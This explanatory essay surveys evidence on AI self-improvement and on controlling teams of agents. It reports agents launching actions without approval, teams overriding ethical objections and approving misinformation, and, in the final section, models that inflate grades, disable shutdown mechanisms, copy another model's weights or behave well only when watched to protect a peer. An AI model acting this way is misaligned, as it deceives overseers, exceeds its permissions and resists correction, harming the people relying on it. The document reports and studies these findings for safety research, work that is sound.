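The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing, while two people working for a week put in perhaps 80 hours, so the effort was unequal. The solution did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, so the experiment shows that a team of agents can search well for a solution once someone has defined success, but not that the team could have found a problem worth solving.

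The remaining objection is that choosing problems is the most important part of research. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Chan and colleagues cite an automated system whose paper passed peer review, but at a workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference.

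Anthropic replies that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it, that agents can already do much of this, and that even if people had to choose every direction, each person could direct far more work. Anthropic also thinks that models' judgement may be improving. It asked models to suggest the next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. A judge model rated the suggestion from Anthropic's best model above the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. So models can often improve on a poor decision, but they don't yet make better decisions than researchers in general.

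The premise is therefore true of a large and growing part of AI research, but not all of it. A good reply is that people can direct the rest, but this weakens the conclusion because human attention remains one of the inputs that limit each round of improvement.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

Agents can improve without changing the underlying model by rewriting their harness, the code around the model. The idea goes back to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang et al., 2025) uses tests instead.

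The system keeps an archive of coding agents. In each iteration, it picks one agent, which edits its own code to produce a new one. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and keeps it if it still works as a coding agent, even if it scores lower than its parent, because a mediocre agent may later have better descendants.

Over 80 iterations, the success rate on SWE-bench, a set of bugs from real software projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Changes to the agents included better tools for editing files and ways of comparing several solutions. These improvements also help with the next round, since rewriting an agent is a programming task.

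The gains can be expected to run out for two reasons. First, the language model stays the same, so performance is limited to what the best possible harness can get from it. Second, the agents can't change the search process, which decides which agents to keep and which to develop further, so the method for finding improvements stays the same even as their programming improves.

Newer systems address the second limit. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its descendants perform instead of by its own score. Live-SWE-Agent changes its tools while working on a task. The most ambitious system is Hyperagents (2026), which also lets agents edit the procedure for modifying agents and has produced gains in several domains, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). The underlying model still limits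 all these designs.

### Training on what a group produced

A group of agents can also produce data for training its own models. *Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam et al., 2025) starts with several copies of one model and has them debate a set of questions. The method treats the majority's final answer as correct, so it needs no answer key. Some copies then train on their own initial answers that agreed with the majority. Other copies act as critics and train on examples in which the discussion led to the accepted answer. Each copy trains on a different set of texts, which keeps the copies from becoming identical.

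A group of agents running on the small model Phi-3 improved its accuracy on mathematics problems from 58.8% to 66.0% over five rounds of training. With Mistral, another small model, accuracy rose from 22.5% to 28.2%. A single model that trained on its own answers stopped improving after one round and then got worse. This is one of the few direct comparisons of how long a group and a single agent can keep improving.

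The weakness is the majority vote. If most copies make the same mistake, training makes them repeat it more often, and later votes will confirm it. Training the copies on different data only reduces this problem, since they all start from the same model. A program that checks the answers would remove the problem, but such programs exist only for some subjects.

More recent methods, such as those in *Learning from Self-Debate* and *s³*, also train agents for their role in a group. This training can help a group work together better, but neither paper shows that a trained group can design a better training method, which self-sustaining improvement would require.

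### Research that leads to the next model

The third way of using the results, and the most important for the companies' plans, is to have agents do some of the research and engineering behind the next model. That model then runs better agents.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is an early example. It maintains a population of programs that each try to solve a problem. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains, a language model modifies some of the better programs, and an evaluator scores the new versions. The best ones go back into the population. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey, lists its uses in data centre scheduling, chip design and the low-level code that multiplies matrices.

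Some of these results fed back into AI development. Google DeepMind reported that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. A 23% speedup of one important piece of code cut the training time of Gemini, the model family behind AlphaEvolve, by 1%. A model thus helped to train its successor, but the gain was small. At 1% a round, doubling the speed of training would take about 70 rounds.

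People also did essential work by supplying the problem, the first program and the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months learning how to guide the system to valid solutions. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (May 2026) still describes the same division of labour. Open versions have made the method widely available. One of them, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

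By 2026, the companies were using agents for much more than separate optimization problems. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up a program that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The result depends on how inefficient the original program is, so real training runs would not become 52 times faster.

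OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents now amount to a research intern, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In August 2026, its research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, but this figure measures how long agents ran, not how much they achieved. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

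Such figures measure activity, which may not translate into better models. Staff surveys are also weak evidence. In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude as without AI. METR (2026) had serious doubts about an earlier survey at the company because of its sample size and question framing, and because developers tend to misjudge how much AI helps them.

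In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal information. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR concluded that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Still, METR is independent and has no product to sell, and its estimate makes the third premise hard to dispute. AI systems are contributing to better AI systems, and the effect is probably large enough to change the pace of progress.

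### Whether the gains grow or shrink

Whether this process can sustain itself depends on how each round's gain compares with the one before. Suppose the first round makes the agents 10% more productive, and each later gain is $q$ times the previous one. If $q$ is less than 1, the gains add up to a finite total:

$$10\% + 10\%\,q + 10\%\,q^2 + \dots = \frac{10\%}{1-q}$$

If the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the one before, the gains add up to 20%, or about 21% if they compound. If every gain is 10%, growth is exponential. If each gain is larger than the last, growth accelerates. The table shows productivity as a multiple of its starting value.

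| Each gain compared with the previous one | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| Equal | 1.61 | 2.59 | 6.73 |
| One tenth larger | 1.78 | 4.36 | 134 |

Equal, growing and shrinking gains are hard to tell apart early on. After five rounds, productivity is only about 10% higher with growing gains than with equal gains, but after twenty rounds it is 20 times as high. Shrinking gains can also add up. If each gain is 90% of the previous one, productivity still ends up at about 2.65 times its starting level.

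METR's estimate that progress has doubled in speed isn't enough to determine which case applies. It compares one period with an earlier one, so it measures a single gain, and finding the ratio between successive gains requires at least two. The record for the time horizon is longer. According to Chan and colleagues, it doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024, which looks like growing gains. But spending on computing power rose steeply over the same years, so the acceleration may not have come from AI's own contribution. Epoch AI also found that the acceleration it could measure was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can train models on automatically checked answers.

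Chan and colleagues approach the question with a model from the economics of innovation. Let $A$ be the quality of AI software and $E$ the amount of research labour. Then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ measures how much additional labour speeds up progress, and $\beta$ how much harder new ideas become to find. Once agents do all the research, better software means more or better agents, so the model assumes that $E$ is proportional to $A$. The growth rate of $A$ is then proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. It rises as the software improves if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, or in other words if the ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$ is greater than 1.

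Estimates from three areas of AI research put $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9. With the average values, $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, nine doublings take

$$4.5 \times \frac{1-0.76^9}{1-0.76} \approx 17\ \text{months}$$

By then, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start. If the series never ended, infinitely many doublings would occur within 19 months, which is impossible. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the model breaks down in the limit and that $r$ must eventually fall below 1, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before that.

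The estimates are also uncertain well before progress reaches any such limit. In two of the three areas, the 90% interval for $r$ includes values below 1, where progress would slow down. The estimated $\lambda$ of 1.40 is especially hard to accept for teams of agents. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast, as if each newcomer contributed more than the people already there. Copies of one model duplicate work and share errors, so each added copy should contribute less than those already there. If $\lambda$ were 0.8 and $\beta$ stayed the same, each doubling would take about 16% longer than the one before.

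Chan and colleagues note that the estimate of $r$ could be too high because the number of researchers and the amount of computing power grew together in the past, so the calculation may credit researchers with progress that came from more powerful computers. The estimate could also be too low, they note, because a better model makes each agent more capable as well as allowing more agents to run. An enormous number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one brilliant one. If so, the argument depends more on improvements in the model than on the size of the team.

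### Computing power and experiment time

The model above leaves out the computing power that experiments need. If agents do their part of the work instantly, but experiments take up half the time of every project, research can go at most twice as fast. This follows from Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit how much faster the whole can go. Anthropic has already run into this limit, since people can't review code as fast as Claude can write it.

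Researchers disagree about how strongly computing power limits progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses Anthropic's estimate that doubling the overall pace would require a roughly 40-fold gain in productivity, about ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood's author guesses that a gain of about 5-fold would be enough, and says a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a figure of around 8-fold. If METR's later estimate that the pace has doubled is right, either researchers' productivity has risen much further or Anthropic's estimate was too high. The second seems more likely, given the gap between the gain Anthropic observed and the gain it said was needed.

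Running more experiments may not be enough for self-improvement if each one needs more computing power. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software improvements alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Small experiments would avoid this problem, but they may not show what works at full size. In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since the company began tracking the number in January 2025. But the company's computing power had also grown significantly, so this doesn't show what would happen with a fixed supply of chips.

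Training also takes time, with large runs lasting three months or more. If every doubling in the example above needed a new three-month run, no doubling could be faster than that, and the third would already reach the limit. Nine doublings would then take about 29 months instead of 17, and growth would stay exponential instead of accelerating. Developers can avoid some of the delay by improving an existing model after its main training, and more efficient methods can shorten the runs. It is unclear how much either will help.

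The available evidence rules out strongly shrinking gains over the past two years, at least for programming and other checkable work. The fourth premise requires that gains would stay equal or grow even if computing power stopped growing, which the evidence does not establish. Chan and colleagues think that AI's contribution has not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it. Better estimates would require companies to disclose how they divide their spending among people, experiments and computing power for research agents.

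### Societies, patchworks and institutions

The four premises describe a research group that builds its own successor. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect the next leap in intelligence to be less centralised and to come from people and huge numbers of agents that copy themselves, divide up problems and recombine the results. They call the idea of a single mind improving itself "almost certainly wrong" and argue that earlier leaps came from new forms of social organisation. In their account, language allowed knowledge to accumulate across generations, and writing and bureaucracy made institutions more capable than the people in them. A Sumerian scribe, for example, kept grain accounts without understanding what the system did for the economy.

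The history is a good argument that groups can become more capable while their members stay the same. The evidence from AI is weaker. Evans and colleagues rely on the "society of thought" in reasoning models, which is the work of one agent under the definition used here. They also use "intelligence explosion" differently. They say that in a sense it is already here, and they do not claim that each round of improvement speeds up the next. A society of agents could grow more capable for decades without meeting the fourth premise.

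In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) consider a case that needs even less self-improvement. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, may first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents with complementary skills. For example, an agent good at law, another good at programming and a third good at negotiation could together run a company that none of them could run alone. The agents might belong to a formal group, or they might just trade with each other and combine their skills in the way that market prices combine information no single trader has.

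This possibility depends almost entirely on groups outperforming their members, which is most plausible when agents have different tools and information. But such agents still have to pass on what they find, and most of the groups in Anthropic's hidden-facts experiment failed to do so. If a patchwork AGI did arise, tests of individual models might not detect it, because no single model would have general intelligence. The tests for emergent capability described earlier would also be hard to apply, since nobody would know the total token budget of a market of agents belonging to different companies.

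Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI is a transformative technology and take recursive self-improvement seriously, but they disagree about how quickly AI's effects will arrive. They expect human and organisational change to limit that pace more than AI's capabilities do. For example, AI may make drug discovery much faster, but clinical trials still take years. They also ask how regulators could make testing faster without making it less safe.

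This disagreement with Chan and colleagues is smaller than it appears. Delays in clinical trials don't slow the training of AI models, so institutions could limit the effects on society while progress inside the companies accelerated. Chan and colleagues also expect physical experiments and regulation to slow some applications, and they worry that these will include defences. For instance, a vaccine has to be manufactured and given to one person at a time, while an engineered virus can spread by itself.

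The two groups differ more on AI research itself. Agents can take over nearly all of it soon if most of it resembles optimizing a program against a fixed score, but if progress depends on open-ended judgement, their success on checkable tasks is a poor guide to whether they can. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their test of open-ended research regularly with newer models and better harnesses. If expert reviewers began to accept the agents' papers, that would be strong evidence against the wider gap the group describes.

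## Controllability: whether well-behaved agents make a well-behaved team

As agents take over more research and programming, people need to be able to set a system's goal, see what it does, correct it and stop it. This ability is called *controllability*. AI companies mostly test their models one agent at a time. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), a commentary from the Cooperative AI Foundation, names only two examples of multi-agent tests in the safety documents that companies publish with their models. Testing agents separately is enough only if their good behaviour carries over to the group.

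Controllability differs from *corrigibility* and *alignment*, which are properties of the system itself. A corrigible system is ready to accept correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it. An aligned system does what its developers and users intend, including staying within ethical limits. A well-aligned team could still be hard to stop because its agents run on computers all over the world, while somebody could easily stop a badly aligned team if they can unplug it.

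### Four powers

**Setting the goal** takes one message when there is one agent. In a team with an orchestrator, the sub-agents receive only what the orchestrator passes on. Suppose the council asks for the cheapest electric fleet that keeps every village route, but the orchestrator tells the price agent only to find the cheapest fleet. The plan may then drop village routes even though the price agent followed its instruction correctly.

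**Seeing** what a team does means reading many records instead of the one a single agent produces, and the number may not be known in advance. OpenAI's developer guide describes a feature that lets a root agent create a tree of sub-agents, which share its model and tools and message one another. Large groups also write more than anyone can read. At ten seconds each, the 2.7 million messages from the Navier–Stokes run would take one person about ten months to read without a break.

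Correcting a single agent means adding a message to its context. In a team, the correction has to reach every agent whose work depends on it, and the files they have already written have to be updated. If the council lowers the required range of the buses from 300 kilometres to 200 and only the editor receives the message, the price agent keeps looking for buses with a 300-kilometre range.

**Stopping** a single agent means ending one loop. Stopping a group means finding every running agent, including those that other agents started. Stopping only one may achieve little. For example, if the agents share a task queue and the stopped agent's task returns to it, another agent can finish the task. Stopping all the agents at once is easy when they run in one harness, and much harder when they belong to different companies.

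### From corrigible agents to a corrigible group

These are practical difficulties, and better software can reduce them. It is tempting to think that nothing else stands in the way of control if each agent is cooperative:

1. Every member of the group accepts correction.
2. The group acts only through its members.
3. Therefore the group accepts correction.

The flaw is in the first premise, which is ambiguous. Testing one agent shows that it accepts correction when it works alone, but the conclusion requires an agent that accepts correction whatever the other agents do. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that agents can meet the weaker condition and fail the stronger one.

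Their proof builds on the single-agent model in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017). The agent can take an action at once, wait for a person's decision, or switch itself off. It is uncertain how much the action is worth to the person. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 5 on average if the person approves the action only when it is good. The agent's uncertainty therefore gives it a reason to leave the decision to the person.

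People make mistakes, however, and may veto a good action. In the model, $\beta$ measures how error-prone the person is. If the agent's estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, Agrawal and colleagues show that it prefers to wait exactly when

$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, the agent waits if its estimate is between −0.5 and 0.5. Above that range it is confident enough to act without asking, and below it the agent switches itself off.

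The smallest example with two agents comes from an earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues. Two countries each use an agent to defend against cyberattacks. Both agents detect the same threat and choose at the same time. Each cell of the table lists agent 1's payoff first and agent 2's second.

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
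| **Agent 1 waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| **Agent 1 switches off** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 is off, agent 1 gets 5 for waiting and 4 for acting, so it waits. By symmetry, agent 2 waits if agent 1 is off, so each agent is corrigible when tested alone. But if agent 2 acts, agent 1 gets 3 for acting and 2 for waiting, so it also acts.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no agent would gain by changing only its own. This game has two, one in which both agents wait and one in which both act. Agrawal and colleagues call a group corrigible only if waiting together is an equilibrium and, in every equilibrium, no agent strictly prefers another choice to waiting. This group fails the second condition.

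That definition is demanding, since the agents could also settle on waiting, which is better for both. Suppose agent 1 believes that agent 2 will act with probability $p$. Acting is then worth $4-p$ on average and waiting $6-4p$, so agent 1 waits as long as $p$ is below two thirds. In this example, control breaks down only if the agents strongly distrust each other. The agents also serve two countries with different interests, unlike a team that works for one person.

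### One manager and two campaigns

The published version of the paper gives a worse case, in which both agents answer to the same person. Each agent can launch an advertising campaign without permission, ask the marketing manager, or scrap the campaign. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second 60%. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other agent's to be worth −0.48, with $\sigma = 1$ and $\beta = 1$. Since 0.48 is below the limit of 0.5, each agent would wait for the manager if the other agent were off.

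If both agents wait, they expect payoffs of 0.39 and 0.40. But the first agent expects 0.41 if it launches while the second waits, so it launches. The second agent then expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting, so it launches too. The first agent now expects −0.10, but going back to waiting would lower that to −0.18. Both campaigns start without the manager's approval, although both agents expected a better result from waiting together.

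If an agent waits, the manager can run only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money. Launching its own campaign prevents this by taking part of the budget. This reason to act depends on the manager making mistakes. If the manager always picked the better outcome, waiting would be at least as good as acting, whatever the other agent did.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that if the values of the agents' actions add up, the group is corrigible exactly when each member is. With two agents, the second agent's contribution is the same whether the first acts, waits or switches off, so it cancels out when comparing these options. The argument extends to any number of agents.

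When the joint value of two actions differs from the sum of their separate values, an agent's decision depends on its *marginal contribution*, the difference its action makes given what the other agent does. Suppose running two campaigns together adds a bonus of 0.15. An agent that expects 0.40 from its own campaign would wait if it were alone. If the other campaign is already running, its contribution rises to 0.55, which is above the limit, so it acts. An agent that expects 0.20 would still wait, so a small bonus only changes the behaviour of agents already near the limit.

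The shared budget has a larger effect. By the same condition, both agents launching is an equilibrium whenever each has optimism above 0.3 about its own campaign and equal pessimism about the other. An agent alone would wait at any level of optimism up to 0.5. The failure therefore occurs across a wide range of beliefs, not only for the chosen numbers.

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) presents an earlier model in which corrigibility also depends on what the agents believe and how rational the person is. Two robots can each act or ask for supervision, and are unsure which of two games they are playing. In one pairing of games, a robot asks for supervision more often, under some conditions, as the person becomes less rational. This would be hard to guess from the behaviour of one robot.

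Both papers describe agents that calculate expected payoffs, and nobody has shown that language models choose this way. In the model by Agrawal and colleagues, the agents also cannot communicate or update their beliefs. Communication might help them agree to wait, or it might let them mislead each other. The result refutes the general inference but doesn't indicate how often real teams will fail. It depends on agents being able to act without permission. If the advertising system accepts no launch without the manager's signature, the agents' preferences matter much less.

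### Business goals and ethical limits

Experiments with real models have mostly tested alignment, meaning whether a team keeps to the limits its members respect when working alone. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks. In ten of them, a team of AI consultants wrote a business proposal. The researchers based these scenarios on actions by US federal agencies against companies, such as one over a bank's discriminatory lending. In the other two, a team of programmers built a news recommender or a program that decides which hospital patients to treat.

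Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents scored higher on business goals on average than single agents, but lower on ethics. For the consulting proposals, a language model graded ethics from 1 to 7 using eight principles adapted from Anthropic's published rules for Claude. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams. Refusals received a perfect ethics score, and excluding them reduced the gap by about 22%, to 2.27 points.

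Human raters, like the automatic grader, scored the single agents' proposals higher than the teams'. They read 74 proposals without knowing who had written them and judged what would happen if each were carried out. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single agents' proposals averaged 0.72 and the teams' 0.38, compared with 0.85 and 0.42 from the automatic grader. The raters were crowdworkers, so this shows agreement with ordinary moral judgement but doesn't test agreement with experts in ethics or law.

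"More effective" and "less aligned" are close to being one finding on these tasks, because the researchers chose problems in which unethical solutions bring better business results. On the hospital task, the teams gained 0.163 on the business score and lost 0.154 on the ethics score. They may have been no better at the work, and only given more weight to business results and less to ethics.

The records of the consulting teams suggest how this happened. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, did their tasks without considering the whole project. Some of these narrower agents ignored emails from the agents that objected, and then stopped writing to them. A team can therefore continue its work after a member refuses, whereas a refusal by an agent working alone would end it.

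Suppose each of ten agents independently refuses a harmful request 90% of the time, and the team complies if any one of them does. A single agent then complies 10% of the time, while the team complies $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%, of the time. Copies of one model would tend to refuse the same requests, so the team's real rate would be lower than 65%, but still higher than a single agent's.

Review was the weak point in the software teams. Reviewers generally ran the existing tests and accepted the work. In one run, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced method, but approved the proposal without mentioning that the two conflicted.

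### A sepsis program built by nine agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examines why this happens and what prevents it. In the main task, agents wrote a program that decides whether to treat or discharge intensive care patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One team had a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. The manager split the work into eight modules and gave one to each coder. The coders shared a folder but could not message one another. For comparison, a single agent built the whole program.

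The instructions contained two goals. The program should catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and the average cost should be at most 1,000 dollars per patient. A treatment costs 4,000 dollars and a discharge 500, and a patient with untreated sepsis dies. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. If the program treats $x$ patients, the budget requires

$$4000x + 500(100-x) \le 100{,}000$$

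which gives $x \le 14.3$. The budget pays for 14 treatments per 100 patients, so even a perfect program could treat only half of the 28 sepsis cases. Catching 95% means treating at least 27 patients, which costs an average of 1,445 dollars per patient. The agents had to decide which goal to give up, and by how much.

The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the program treated. In a second task, which involved a news recommender, the score was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points the ordinary team scored below the single agent.

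| Model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the 59-point gap means that the team's program missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's did. The best remedy raised the Mythos Preview teams' average by 84 points, and no score can exceed 100, so the ordinary teams averaged at most 16%. The budget cannot explain the gap, because it had room for 14 treatments and these teams caught fewer than five of the 28 cases on average. The single agents averaged 59 points more, or at most about 75%, so they were well short of the safety goal too.

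The single agent is a debatable standard for a task with impossible instructions. Srinivasan and colleagues use it because it had the whole problem in its context and the model's ethics training applied to it directly. Arguably, the right response was to report the conflict and let a person choose, which the score doesn't measure. The experiment therefore shows that a team can set different priorities from a single agent, but not whether the team would accept a correction.

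### Diffusion of responsibility

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of group members to leave to others a problem that each would have dealt with alone. The term comes from 1968 research by the psychologists Darley and Latané on bystanders in emergencies. In the sepsis team, each coder might test only its own module, so that no agent ran the whole program on real patient data. Or an agent might see that the program was missing patients but do nothing because the problem lay outside its assignment.

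To measure this, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every agent's record and mark whether the agent had tested the whole program, found that the program was harming patients, and tried to fix it. Claude had to support each mark with a quotation from the record. The researchers then calculated how much of the single agents' lead remained when they compared runs in which the agents had behaved alike. The figures combine all five models.

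| Runs compared | Single agents' lead |
|---|---|
| All runs | 24.1 points |
| Runs alike in testing | 18.4 points |
| Runs alike in testing and finding harm | 16.8 points |
| Runs alike in testing, finding harm and trying to fix it | 3.9 points |

The three behaviours account for 84% of the single agents' advantage ($(24.1-3.9)/24.1$). The largest drop, 12.9 points, came when the researchers added attempts at a fix, although the size of each drop depends on the order in which they added the behaviours.

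This calculation cannot prove that the behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers decided which runs used a team but not which agents tested or repaired the program. Trying to fix a program that misses patients is also very close to what the score measures. Sonnet 4.6 had each run's final result in its context when it marked the records, which could have influenced the marks even though it was required to provide quotations.

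There is also a more innocent explanation, though it is incomplete. The manager gave each coder one module, so a coder that stays within its module is following instructions. Developers want this because an agent that rewrites other people's work on its own initiative can cause harm. In another version of the team, the instructions made every coder personally responsible for the whole system's safety and required it to fix any safety problem it saw, in any module. This did not reliably close the gap. Giving the same authority to just one coder worked much better, as one would expect if agents tend to neglect a responsibility they all share.

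### A safety lead and a written specification

The most successful remedy had two parts. The manager appointed one coder as *safety lead*, who was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any file. Before splitting up the work, the manager also wrote a *safety specification*, a document describing what safety required of the whole system, and gave it to every coder. The table shows how many points each arrangement gained over the ordinary team, averaged across the five models.

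| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent, for comparison | 24.1 | 12.4 |

On the sepsis task, the lead and the specification together brought teams on all five models up to the level of single agents. The remedy also worked when the researchers looked at the worst runs, which a good average can hide. Teams with the remedy scored about as well as a single agent with two extra sentences about safety in its instructions, so it did more than restore a single agent's usual behaviour.

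A higher score isn't always better, because a program that treats every patient catches every case but ignores the budget. The safety specification seems to work partly by making agents more cautious. It raised the sepsis score without making them test the program or look for harm more often. The three behaviours explained only 6% of its effect, compared with 76% of the safety lead's. The two probably complement each other because the lead finds and repairs problems, while the specification changes how every coder writes its module.

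The group chat did not help consistently. With Mythos Preview, it raised the score on the sepsis task by 54 points, closing most of the gap, but with Opus 4.6 the score fell by about three points. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that more capable models may coordinate better on safety when they can exchange messages, but two tasks are too few to establish this.

Peer review did not close the gap in any of the three forms tested: separate reviewers, coders reviewing one another, or the manager reviewing everything. Asking reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system didn't reliably help either. A reviewer who approves one module at a time can find each one correct while the finished program sends sick patients home. Unlike a reviewer, the safety lead has authority over the result and can repair it directly.

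### How far the result extends

Teams again did worse than single agents on the news recommender, but diffusion of responsibility explains much less of this gap. The program had to choose 50 of 90 articles, with at most 5% misinformation and at least five million views. These goals also conflicted, because the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. Testing, finding harm and attempting a fix explained only 16% of the single agents' advantage, and that share was not statistically significant. These steps consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

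One reason is that agents rarely noticed harm on this task. At least one agent noticed it in about 7% of the ordinary team runs, compared with 27% on the sepsis task. The scoring also left less room for differences, because only 45 of the 90 articles were genuine and a full list of 50 had to include at least five that were misinformation.

Shen and colleagues point to another possible cause. In their version of the recommender task, single agents mostly combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while teams almost always left the choice to a language model without such safeguards. Splitting up the task may therefore have changed the design before any agent could notice a problem and ignore it. A safety lead who repairs the finished program would help less with a change in design, and the lead alone gained only 1.5 points on this task.

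Combining the safety lead with the specification was still the best remedy, closing about two thirds of the gap between teams and single agents. The combination also worked on the consulting tasks with Opus 4.1, where an independent ethics lead replaced the safety lead, so there is broader evidence that the remedy works than that the explanation is right.

Shen and colleagues found some evidence that the problem disappears as models improve. With Claude Opus 4.5, the teams' deficit in ethics fell from 0.483 to 0.045 on the consulting tasks and from 0.154 to 0.007 on the hospital task, but it stayed at 0.142 on the news recommender. Srinivasan and colleagues later included newer models in their tests, and these had the largest gaps on the sepsis task. The two studies organised their teams differently, so their numbers are not directly comparable. Together they give no reason to expect that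 a more capable model will form a better-behaved team.

Mythos Preview is the clearest example of why one test is not enough to generalise from. Its gap between team and single-agent behaviour was the smallest of any model on the news recommender but the largest on the other task. A company that had tested only the news recommender would have concluded that a Mythos Preview team behaved almost exactly like a single agent.

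Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. Shen and colleagues also tested two OpenAI models and found no general gap in them, but this is weak evidence that those models are safer in teams. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores both alone and in a team, which left little room for a decline. GPT-5-mini often failed to send its emails in the right format, so its teams barely functioned.

### Agents that protect other agents

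In the sepsis experiment, no agent had a reason to resist its supervisors. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested whether an agent will help a person shut down a different agent. They gave eight models a routine job, such as grading another agent's work or moving files off a server. Each model could work out from company documents or its stored notes that doing the job properly would lead to the other agent's shutdown. The instructions never asked it to prevent this.

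All eight models sometimes protected the other agent. They inflated its grades, switched off the shutdown mechanism, copied its *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server, or behaved correctly only when they expected people to be watching. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that, in 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of an agent it had worked well with. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually refused openly and argued that the other agent deserved an appeal.

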